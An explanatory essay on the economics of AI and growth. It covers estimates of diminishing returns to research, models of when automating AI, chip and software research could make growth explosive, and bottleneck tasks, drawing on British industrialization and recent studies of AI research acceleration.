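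Data centres, like cotton mills, are built where energy is available. A nineteenth-century city gained from nearby coal because coal was expensive to move and factories brought jobs. A data centre employs few people and can serve customers on another continent far more easily than a mill could. Cheap electricity may therefore determine where the computing happens but not which countries gain most from it.

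Chips are less like coal, because companies manufacture them and can build more factories. A shortage of chip packaging is partly a shortage of the kind of specialised skill that Watt needed from Wilkinson. AI could ease it by helping engineers design better chips and production methods, which would in turn help AI research. More efficient chips would get more computation from each unit of electricity, as Watt's condenser got more work from each unit of coal. A data centre could then do more with the power it already had, but it would not be connected to the grid any sooner.

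## Estimating the returns to research

Coal, wages and land affected how many inventions people put to use. To forecast growth, economists also have to estimate how many inventions extra research would produce. They usually do this with an equation called the idea production function.

### The idea production function

The equation is

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure by TFP, and dA/dt is the flow of new ideas each year. R is research effort. δ covers everything else that makes research more or less productive, such as how easily researchers can access existing knowledge. λ measures how much the flow of new ideas increases when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the flow. If λ is lower, the flow less than doubles because some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work.

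β is the degree of diminishing returns. When β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep the stock of ideas growing at a constant rate forever. When it is between 0 and 1, the same researchers find more ideas each year, but not enough more to keep up the growth rate. When it is above 1, they find fewer ideas each year.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

growth of ideas = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β.

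This rate stays constant only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. R^λ grows λ times as fast as R, and A^β grows β times as fast as A, so in the steady state

growth of ideas = λ × growth of research effort ÷ β.

If λ is 1, β is 3.1 and research effort grows by 4% a year, ideas grow by 4 ÷ 3.1, or about 1.3% a year. The economy tends to return to this rate because faster growth in ideas makes research harder more quickly. If ideas grew by 2% a year for a while, the difficulty of research would rise by 6.2% a year, faster than research effort, and growth would slow.

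If research effort stops growing, the growth rate after t years is

starting rate ÷ (1 + β × starting rate × t).

If research effort stopped growing, growth would halve from 1.3% in 25 years and fall to about 0.26% after a century. The stock of ideas would rise by about 68% over that century, whereas it would more than triple if research effort kept growing. A one-off doubling of research effort, on top of its usual growth, would double growth at first, but growth would gradually return to 1.3%, with productivity about 25% above its old path.

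The steady-state formula assumes that growth settles at a steady rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) shows that innovation can instead swing between high and low periods if existing knowledge hinders new discoveries strongly enough and old knowledge becomes obsolete. The paper presents the parameter values that produce these swings as a stress test of the theory, not as estimates from data.

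### American research since 1930

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which β is zero, so having more researchers makes growth permanently faster. American research effort then kept rising while growth stayed roughly flat, and in 1995 Charles Jones proposed diminishing returns as the explanation.

The standard measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divide research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. For the whole American economy, spending is investment in intellectual property from the national accounts, and the output of ideas is TFP growth. Research productivity is the growth of ideas divided by research effort. With λ set to 1,

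β = yearly fall in research productivity ÷ yearly growth of ideas.

Research productivity fell by about 5.1% a year between 1930 and 2015, while TFP grew by about 1.65% a year. The ratio of these two rates gives the headline estimate of 3.1.

That figure depends on whose wage is used. As more Americans went to college, the average graduate may have become less able, so the wage of an equally able researcher may have risen faster than the average graduate's. In that case, research spending hired fewer researchers of a given ability than the average graduate's wage suggests. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues (2019) add one percentage point a year to wage growth in their online appendix, and β falls to 2.5. Using GDP per person instead of the wage gives 2.6. The table shows their results with the first adjustment.

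| Measure of progress | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, whole economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 |
| TFP in agriculture (US research) | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 |
| Corn yield (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 |
| Corn yield (including crop protection) | 1969–2009 | −5.2% | 3.8 |
| Cotton yield (including crop protection) | 1969–2009 | +2.3% | −1.7 |
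| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −2.5% | – |

Chips have the lowest positive β in the table, even though doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density doubled about every two years, increasing roughly three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell only about 0.2% for each 1% increase in density. Corn yields only about doubled between 1960 and 2015, so a similar fall in research productivity gives a much higher β.

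Drug research shows how much estimates of research productivity depend on the choice of output. Spending, measured in researchers, rose ninefold from 1970, while the number of new drugs approved each year hardly changed until a recent increase. Research productivity was below its 1970 level by a factor of 11 in 2007 and a factor of 5 in 2014. Counting approvals gives a blockbuster the same weight as a drug that hardly anyone takes, so it cannot show whether newer drugs were better. Cotton is a clear exception to Bloom and colleagues' claim that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look".

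### Evidence from patents and firms

TFP growth is an indirect measure of ideas, because regulation, competition and other things also affect it. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, therefore test separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth. They match patents to census records for all American firms with employees.

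They answer yes to both questions. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 1% got about 0.26% more patents, and by the 2010s it got 0.48% more. Patents per dollar did fall among publicly listed firms, which many earlier studies relied on. But those firms' share of patents has shrunk, and even their heavily cited and breakthrough patents per dollar increased. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The part of growth that patents do not explain fell, especially after 2002.

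What rising patents per dollar imply about β depends on how much each patent adds to the stock of ideas. If each adds a fixed amount, the rise implies only that β is below 1, because the flow of new ideas can rise while the growth rate of the stock falls. If each adds a fixed percentage, β is below zero. Neither result is compatible with a β of 3.1. But patents cover only some of an economy's ideas, and Fort and colleagues accept that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may be getting harder to find.

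They also object that Bloom and colleagues fit a separate β to each sector and period. An equation whose β can change to suit the data will always fit the past, so it is a weak basis for predicting the future.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper on American manufacturing, finds that returns to research rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but that rivalry between firms also increased and new technology became obsolete sooner. When a firm gains sales by making a rival's product obsolete, the economy gains less than the firm does. This could explain why research is productive inside firms while the overall growth that Bloom and colleagues measure is slow. If so, the estimate of 3.1 partly reflects how firms compete, which AI could change for better or worse.

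### Britain before research laboratories

Estimating β for industrialization would require a measure of research effort from before anyone kept research budgets. *Four Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Madsen, Ang and Banerjee, 2010), the longest study, uses patent applications by British residents from 1620 to 2006 to compare Jones's theory with Schumpeterian theory. In Jones's theory, research effort has to keep growing to sustain economic growth. In Schumpeterian theory, the number of products grows with the workforce and spreads research more thinly, so growth depends on research per worker.

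They found that the Schumpeterian theory fits better. Patents per worker rose for about three centuries and levelled off after 1890. Output per worker grew by an average of 0.07% a year from 1620 to 1825, 1.28% from 1825 to 1890 and 1.49% from 1890 to 2005. The two series diverge between 1750 and 1820, when patenting surged but output per worker barely grew. Like Bouscasse and colleagues, they attribute this to rapid population growth.

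The choice of theory matters a lot for AI. In the Schumpeterian theory, doubling research per worker raises growth permanently. In Jones's theory with β at 3.1, the same doubling eventually raises productivity by about 25% but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. The British evidence is not enough to decide between the theories, because many other things also rose until the late nineteenth century and then levelled off.

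Patents are a doubtful measure of research effort. Madsen and colleagues treat them as an input to research in their British study, but Fort and colleagues treat them as an output. If they are an output, the British study mainly tests whether inventions raised growth and gives little evidence of how much research each invention took.

A patent count records the timing of invention and the names of inventors. Madsen and colleagues cite findings that 87% of Britain's great inventors between 1750 and 1930 held patents, and that the tendency to patent did not shift within industries. But a person who patented one invention may have kept others secret, and the spinning jenny and the steam engine hardly show up in the totals. Fees also distort the count. When Britain cut them sharply in 1852, applications jumped without a matching rise in inventiveness.

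Occupational records include people whom patents miss, such as the mechanics Kelly and colleagues counted in the 1851 census, but they do not show how much time anyone spent inventing. Hargreaves would appear as a weaver, and Watt for some years as a surveyor. Suppose the number of mechanics grew by 1% a year for a century while the share of their time spent improving machines rose from 1% to 5%. Research effort would have grown by 2.6% a year, so a steady-state estimate of β based on the number of mechanics would be less than half the true figure.

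Industrial Britain was also far from a steady state. By Crafts's estimates, TFP growth rose roughly sevenfold between 1800–1830 and 1856–1873, so the growth rate was rising by about 4% a year. If λ was 1 and δ was constant, research effort must have grown by more than 4% a year for β to be above zero.

If research grew more slowly than that, the most likely explanation within this equation is that δ rose, which is how it would represent Mokyr's Industrial Enlightenment. Without a record of research hours, a forecaster cannot tell a rising δ from a low β. The difference matters because a one-off improvement in access to knowledge stops adding to growth once everyone has that access, while a low β continues to affect growth.

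### Why estimates vary, and the newest figures for software

Estimates of β differ partly because economists use different methods. In their 2024 survey *Estimating Idea Production*, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho apply several, from simple ratios of growth rates to regressions and Bayesian inference, to cases ranging from economy-wide TFP to software. A ratio needs little data but assumes a steady state. The statistical methods can drop that assumption, but they need data in which research effort varies a lot over time, and it has usually just risen.

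Steady growth also makes it impossible to estimate λ separately from β. If research effort grows by 4% a year and ideas by 1.3%, then λ = 1 with β = 3.1 fits the data as well as λ = 0.5 with β = 1.55. The data determine only the ratio λ/β, which economists call the return to research. It is 0.32 in both cases.

Two estimates of β can also differ without either being wrong, because they measure progress in different units. If a chip's usefulness grows with the square root of its density, then usefulness grows half as fast as density, and the same history gives a β of 0.4 when progress is measured by usefulness and 0.2 when it is measured by density.

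The most recent estimate of the return to AI software research is about 1, roughly three times the figure for the American economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability, which has fallen by about two-thirds each year. It measures research effort by combining staff, computing for experiments and computing that runs AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. Staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so the paper assumes that effort tripled each year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort (ln 3 ÷ ln 3) gives a return of 1.

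Both parts of this ratio are uncertain. The estimates of progress they list range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building one. If research effort tripled each year, the return could be between 0.4 and 2.1. Laboratories do not publish how they divide their research spending, and the mix is changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If such use made up 5% of research spending and progress stayed at threefold a year, the return would drop to about 0.7.

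Some of the measured progress may also have come from larger training runs rather than better research. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new methods help large models more than small ones. If laboratories stopped building larger models, the same research effort might yield less progress.

### How far the estimates apply to AI

A software return of 1 measures savings in computing, so it cannot be used directly in a forecast of GDP. Suppose that making AI software ten times as efficient raised output in the rest of the economy by 10%. Ten times as much software research would then raise that output by only 10%, an economy-wide return of about 0.04. The actual effect of software efficiency on output is unknown, and it may grow as AI does more kinds of work.

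The economy-wide figure has a different weakness, which is that it averages over very different fields, such as chips and corn. If AI speeds up research mainly in fields with a low β, the average will understate its effect, at least until slower fields begin to limit economic growth. The past may also be a poor guide to δ. Mokyr, who doubts that ideas are running out, would expect better scientific instruments to keep making research more productive.

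AI researchers could also have a different λ from human researchers. A thousand copies of one model may all try the same approach, which would lower λ, or they may share results instantly and avoid repeating each other's work, which would raise it. The value of λ affects how quickly the gains arrive. Suppose research effort rose tenfold overnight and then kept growing by 4% a year. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, TFP growth would jump from 1.3% to about 13%, then fall to about 3% after ten years and 2% after twenty. After a decade, TFP would be 78% above its starting level. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1.55, growth would jump only to about 4%, and TFP would be 41% above its starting level after a decade. In both cases TFP would eventually reach about 2.1 times the level on its old path.

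The next table shows how the forecast changes with the return to research. The rows measure progress in different units, and only those for the American economy measure TFP.

| Basis of the estimate | Return (λ/β) | Yearly progress if research grows 4% | Eventual gain from a one-off tenfold rise in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn yield, seed research only | 0.16 | 0.6% | 1.4-fold |
| US economy, β = 3.1 | 0.32 | 1.3% | 2.1-fold |
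| US economy, β = 2.5 | 0.40 | 1.6% | 2.5-fold |
| AI software, slowest progress | 0.37 | 1.5% | 2.3-fold |
| AI software, central estimate | 1.0 | 4% | 10-fold |
| AI software, fastest progress | 2.1 | 8.4% | About 125-fold |
| Chip density | 5 | 20% | 100,000-fold |

The disagreement about wages moves β between 2.5 and 3.1, which changes the growth forecast by only 0.3 percentage points. Applying the figure for AI software to the whole economy would triple the forecast. Anyone who does this therefore needs to explain why farming, medicine and construction would respond to research as software does.

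A low return does not rule out very fast growth, because research effort could also grow much faster than 4% a year. At β = 3.1, TFP growth of 30% a year would require research effort to multiply by about 2.3 every year, and at β = 2.5 by about 1.9. No human workforce could grow that fast for long. Sales of AI computing power have grown slightly faster since 2024, but computing adds to research effort only as far as AI can do the research. Growth would become explosive only if the resulting feedback outweighed diminishing returns, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

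## Adding automated researchers to a growth model

AI could restore the loop between output and ideas that broke when birth rates fell, because output can buy computing power, which can do research. Economists have worked out how strong this loop must be for growth to become explosive in the formal sense.

### Automation before AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) treat AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the spinning jenny and the steam engine. They start from Joseph Zeira's model, in which machines take over one task after another. Growth rises as labour's share of income falls, as in the earlier comparison of labour with land. This implies that two centuries of automation should have raised growth steadily, but American growth and capital's share of income were both fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

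Aghion and colleagues explain this stability by assuming that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. When machines take over a task, its product gets cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so a larger share goes to the tasks that still need workers. In one example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Eventually people do almost none of the tasks, yet growth stays steady and labour still earns about two-thirds of income.

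Automation also spreads machines more thinly. Suppose a machine does as much as a worker, and 300 machines do half of an economy's tasks while 100 workers do the other half. If machines take over half of the workers' tasks, the workers can put twice as much effort into each task they keep, but each automated task has a third fewer machines. Every task now gets the same input, so further automation gains nothing until there are more machines. This matters for AI research because a laboratory with a fixed amount of computing can add "machines" only by running its AI more efficiently.

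### The condition for explosive growth

Davidson and colleagues extend this approach to an economy with several kinds of research, each of which can make the others more productive. Their condition for explosive growth is

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/[(1−α)β_A] > 1.

Each f is the share of work that AI does in one part of the economy, and each β is the degree of diminishing returns in one kind of research. Here α is capital's share of income, so 1−α is labour's share, whereas in Kremer's model α stood for crowding on the land.

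The condition follows from the idea production function and a definition of AI labour:

AI labour = software efficiency × hardware efficiency × spending on computing.

Software efficiency is the work AI does per unit of computation, and hardware efficiency is the computation a dollar buys. If AI labour grows at rate g and the number of human researchers is constant, research effort in software grows at f_S × g. By the steady-state formula, software efficiency then grows at f_S × g ÷ β_S. Likewise, hardware efficiency grows at f_H × g ÷ β_H, and general technology, which covers everything else, grows at f_A × g ÷ β_A.

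Spending on computing grows with output. AI that works in ordinary production raises output growth by f_Y × g. Better general technology also raises it, and because some of the extra output goes into more capital, which raises output again, its effect is divided by labour's share. Adding the growth of software, hardware and spending gives

new growth of AI labour = g × [f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A)].

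If the sum in brackets is above 1, growth in AI labour produces still faster growth in AI labour, but if it is below 1, the acceleration fades. The table shows how much each term adds when AI does 10% of the work, using β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2, β_A = 3.1 and a labour share of two-thirds.

| Term | Where AI works | How this leads to more AI labour | Contribution at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_Y | Ordinary production | Higher output pays for more computing | 0.10 |
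| f_S/β_S | Software research | Each AI worker needs less computing | 0.10 |
| f_H/β_H | Hardware research | Each dollar buys more computing | 0.50 |
| f_A/[(1−α)β_A] | All other research | Higher productivity raises output, which pays for more computing | 0.05 |

Hardware contributes most because chips have a low β. Automating hardware research alone is enough for explosive growth once AI does more than 20% of it, since 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1. If AI does the same share of software and hardware research, the sum is f × (1 + 5), and the threshold is about 17%. If it does the same share of work everywhere, the sum is f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.48), and the threshold is about 13%. Using a labour share of 60% instead of two-thirds would hardly change that last figure.

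The result depends heavily on which research AI automates. If AI automates only software research, it must automate all of it to reach the threshold. Automating all research outside software and hardware, and nothing else, gives a sum of only 0.48, so with these values AI could take over research in medicine, farming and materials science without making growth explosive.

In this model, an f of 13% means that 1% more AI labour raises the effective workforce by 0.13%. Surveying how many researchers use AI would not measure f. The formula treats f as constant. Davidson and colleagues find that if the tasks left to people become bottlenecks, growth can still be explosive, provided automation keeps advancing fast enough.

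### Why the threshold does not give a date

In a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in every other sector. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, a date at which its quantities become infinite. With the values above, software contributes 1 to the sum, hardware 0.25, production 0.05 and other research 0.02, for a total of 1.32. Software automation alone brings the sum to the threshold of 1, and most of the excess comes from automating just 5% of hardware research.

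The condition determines whether growth keeps accelerating. When the singularity arrives also depends on how far the sum exceeds 1 and how fast technology is already improving. The simplest case is hardware research alone. Each 1% improvement in chips then changes their growth rate by (f_H − 0.2)%, so the time to a singularity is

years = 1 ÷ [(f_H − 0.2) × starting growth rate].

If hardware efficiency starts out growing at a continuous rate of 30% a year, the results are as follows.

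| Share of hardware research done by AI | Years until the growth rate doubles | Years until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 167 | 333 |
| 25% | 33 | 67 |
| 30% | 17 | 33 |
| 50% | 5.6 | 11 |
| 100% | 2.1 | 4.2 |

An economy could cross the threshold and show no obvious change for decades. So even if every number in the model is right, a prediction that AI will soon do 21% of chip research does not imply that an explosion will come soon. Forecasting when the explosion would happen also requires a date for the automation itself.

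### How long each round of improvement takes

These equations assume that each improvement immediately helps with further research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this assumption makes a singularity look too easy. AI improves in rounds, and each round takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. Unless the rounds keep getting shorter, only a finite number can finish by any given date, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly.

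An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets this requirement. In the model, AI researchers take two years to double computing speed. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, because engineers have to make and test the new chips, the first 3.75 years are the same. After that, speed doubles every three months, a 16-fold rise each year, for as long as improvements remain to be found.

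That would still be an extraordinary rate of progress. Ord considers it quite plausible that AI-driven growth would accelerate for a period, then continue at a very fast but steady rate, and eventually reach a ceiling, rather than become infinite at a particular date.

Generation times matter most for hardware. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, but designing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, by Ord's estimate. Hardware supplies five of the 7.5 points in the calculation for every sector, so the low thresholds of 13% to 20% rely heavily on the slowest loop. Long generation times affect the simulation less, because software supplies most of its total.

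Ord also objects to the name "intelligence explosion" for models like this one. They measure how efficiently AI can do the work that people already do, so they describe an "efficiency explosion". Ord treats the result as something like a lower bound, since AI could also become more intelligent, but notes that nobody has properly modelled that possibility.

### Testing the result with other values of β

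The estimate of β_S is based on a software return of 1, but the evidence allows returns as low as 0.4, which would make β_S 2.5. The hardware figure is based on transistor density, and it would be 0.4 if computing per dollar rose only with the square root of density. The next table shows the thresholds under these alternatives, and its last column gives the sum for the case that Davidson and colleagues simulate.

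| Values used | Hardware alone | Software and hardware | Every sector | Sum with full software automation and 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2, β_A = 3.1 | 20% | 17% | 13% | 1.32 |
| β_A = 2.5 | 20% | 17% | 13% | 1.33 |
| β_H = 0.4 | 40% | 29% | 20% | 1.20 |
| β_S = 2.5 | 20% | 19% | 15% | 0.72 |
| β_S = 2.5 and β_H = 0.4 | 40% | 34% | 23% | 0.60 |

Choosing 2.5 or 3.1 for the whole economy makes almost no difference, although economists have debated this choice most. Doubling β_H raises the thresholds considerably but leaves the simulated case explosive. A low software return barely moves the thresholds but stops the simulated explosion, which requires a software return of at least 0.68. The software estimate is therefore the most important one to defend when citing the six-year result.

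### Computing for experiments

In the growth model, full automation of software research means more than replacing every researcher, because research also requires expensive computing to test ideas by training AI models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training leading models, and that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

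If AI replaced all the researchers but the computing for experiments stayed fixed, f_S might be about one-third, using labour's share of the cost as a measure of its importance. The sum in the simulated case would then fall from 1.32 to about 0.66. Better chips and higher output would allow larger experiments, but on these figures even that would not quite be enough for explosive growth.

The calculation changes if better software also reduces the computing needed for each experiment. Researchers might be able to use a small model to test ideas that once required a large one, so a fixed stock of computing could support more and more experiments. If the saving matched the gain in software efficiency, f_S would return to 1. But some of the most valuable past improvements helped large models more than small ones, so experiments on small models might miss similar improvements. Cunningham and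 colleagues report that attempts to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing have been inconclusive.

A bottleneck can also cut explosive progress short. Suppose training a model involves two procedures that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if that procedure came to need no computing at all, training would still need half as much as before. Progress would look explosive to anyone measuring the improved procedure, but it would then stop.

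### Efficiency and capability

Standard models often use one number for both the share of tasks AI can do and the computing needed to do them. Tadepalli (2026) separates the two in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing does on those tasks. Tadepalli finds that, with no growth in computing or human staff, AI progress would keep accelerating only if both improved fast enough.

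If AI improves only in efficiency, a laboratory gets more and more AI labour for the tasks that AI can already do, but people still slow down the rest. Improving only capability lets AI do more tasks but spreads the same amount of AI labour across all of them, which is the problem of the 300 machines.

The test for efficiency divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07, just above the required 1. This ratio corresponds to 1/β_S in Davidson and colleagues' condition, so software is close to the threshold in two separate calculations.

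Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation nonprofit METR. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli infers from how task lengths vary in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Nearly half of the horizon's growth came from better software and the rest from more computing. The capability ratio is about 3.5, well above 1, when only the software part is counted.

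Both estimates are rough, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the published ranges. Efficiency passed in 56% of them, capability in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli stresses that these percentages are not probabilities of an explosion, because they depend on the choice of ranges. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of combinations, which is a more reliable finding.

Better measurement of efficiency progress would do the most to settle whether an explosion occurs. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. One, which leaves out improvements that grow with model size, would put the efficiency ratio at only about 0.1.

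The model leaves out computing for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier. But AI never fully automates research in the model, and better-than-human judgement about what to study counts only as a gain in efficiency, so the model may miss a route to faster progress.

### Evidence from AI laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but available computing had grown too, so AI assistance may explain only part of the increase.

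For a laboratory that spends its money well, f_S is closer to AI labour's share of research costs, so these figures do not mean that AI does three-quarters of the research in the growth model's sense. The median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. If that researcher cost $2,000 a day and ran experiments costing $6,000, AI labour would make up about 7% of the total. Nobody outside the company knows the real costs, but this kind of figure would show whether a threshold was near.

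Agents also still depend on people for direction. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures because tasks that resist automation and the supply of computing will become bottlenecks. The models' judgement is improving, though. In a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

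Cunningham and colleagues combine such evidence into a direct test. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. A tenfold rise in effective computing adds about 15 points to the index. With a software return of 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

The best available estimate is that each additional point in a model's score raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence that AI sped up engineers' work was inconclusive. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so they conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though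 it was getting stronger.

This conclusion also depends on the software return. At a return of 2.1, the highest in their range, the threshold falls to about 7%, which 9% would already exceed. At a return of 0.4, the threshold rises to about 38%. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and the latest models may have added more per point than earlier ones.

The gains from faster AI research would still have to spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could improve quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as writing software, without improving as much at other valuable work. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. If that persisted, f_Y would stay small, and an explosion in software might barely affect GDP.

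### What industrialization can and cannot supply

Feedback of this kind is plausible because steam engines, coal mining, metalworking and the science of heat all helped one another advance during industrialization. Kremer's history is a closer parallel because in it higher output led to more researchers, but the evidence for it is weaker.

Labour's share of income is the only quantity in the condition that a historian could estimate directly for industrial Britain. A steam engine could pump water and turn machinery but could not look for a better engine, so the share of research done by machines in 1800 was close to zero. The values of β all come from research done since 1930.

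Mokyr's account bears mainly on δ, which cancels out of the condition for growth to keep accelerating. If AI only made existing knowledge easier to find, as the *Encyclopédie* did, it would make a growth explosion happen sooner if the feedback was already strong enough to produce one, and otherwise cause a temporary surge in growth.

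## Finding the tasks that hold growth back

Even strong feedback between research and output could raise growth slowly, because production needs many tasks and AI will not speed them all up at once. A weak link is a necessary task whose slow improvement limits the output of the whole process. The more other tasks can make up for a weak link, the less it limits output.

### Easy and poor substitution

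Suppose a workshop heats its boiler with equal amounts of coal and wood, and either fuel works equally well. If its supply of coal rises tenfold, it gets 5.5 times as much heat. But if the workshop makes cloth and its spinners become ten times as fast, the weavers can still weave only as much as before, so the extra yarn piles up.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If a task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, buyers use about σ% less of it relative to the other. In this example, σ is infinite for coal and wood and zero for spinning and weaving. Most pairs of tasks fall in between. The table shows how output changes when one of two equally important tasks speeds up and the other does not change.

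| Speed of the first task | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.46 times | 1.33 times | 1.25 times |
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 1.82 times | 1.34 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 1.98 times | 1.35 times |
| Infinite | Infinite | 2 times | 1.35 times |

When σ is below 1, improving the first task alone can raise output only up to a limit. At σ = 0.3, a tenfold improvement brings nearly all of the possible gain.

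### Spinning and weaving

British textiles are the standard historical example. John Kay patented the flying shuttle in 1733. It roughly doubled a weaver's speed, and cotton weavers widely adopted it around 1760. Yarn then became harder to get. Richard Guest's history of the cotton trade describes weavers who walked three or four miles in a morning and called on five or six spinners to collect enough for the day.

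Guest's figure of three helpers for each weaver shows why faster weaving added so little. Suppose a piece of cloth took one day of weaving, one and a half of carding and one and a half of spinning. Doubling the speed of weaving cuts the total from 4 days to 3.5, so the same people can make only 14% more cloth, even if the weavers spend the time they save on carding and spinning. The next table continues the example with a jenny that triples the speed of spinning, as in Allen's central case. The speeds in its last two rows are illustrative round numbers.

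| Stage | Days of carding | Days of spinning | Days of weaving | Cloth from the same workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flying shuttle | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Flying shuttle | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.14 times |
| Spinning jenny | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| Powered carding and spinning, 20 times the original speed | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 6.2 times |
| Power loom, three times as fast as the hand loom | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 12.6 times |

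The shuttle saved half a day when a piece of cloth took four days to make. The power loom saved only a third of a day but doubled output, because by then weaving took up most of the time needed to make a piece.

Bottlenecks also showed inventors which problems to work on. In 1761 the Society of Arts in London offered a prize for a machine that could spin six threads at once. Hargreaves's jenny followed within a few years, and Arkwright's water frame in 1769. Samuel Crompton's mule, which combined features of both, came in 1779. Weaving then became the slow task. In 1784 the clergyman Edmund Cartwright heard some Manchester men predict that the mills would soon spin more cotton than anyone could weave, and in 1785 he patented a power loom.

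The weaving bottleneck was obvious and the reward for removing it was large, but that did not guarantee a quick solution. Cartwright's power loom worked badly, so for decades manufacturers hired more hand weavers. By the 1820s there were about 240,000 in cotton. Merchants also exported yarn for foreigners to weave. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 but 100,000 by 1833.

The evidence that a shortage directed invention is stronger for weaving than for spinning. Hand weavers earned unusually well in the 1790s, as expected if their work was scarce. But Humphries and Schneider found no rise in the price of spinning around 1760, and Lewis Paul had patented a spinning machine in 1738, before the flying shuttle had spread. Spinning took so much labour that inventors had reason to mechanize it even without a shortage.

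### Measuring what automation contributed

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same logic to the American economy. In their model, every task is necessary and either people or machines do it. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. This gives

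TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead.

Baseline growth covers people getting better at their tasks and anything else that raises productivity. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. In American private business between 1950 and 2023, TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital earned 35% of income. Jones and Tonetti estimate that baseline growth was at most −0.1% a year and the machines' lead at least 3.6 percentage points. Multiplying the lead by capital's share and adding baseline growth gives 0.35 × 3.6 − 0.1, or about 1.2% a year, so automation accounts for essentially all of the growth.

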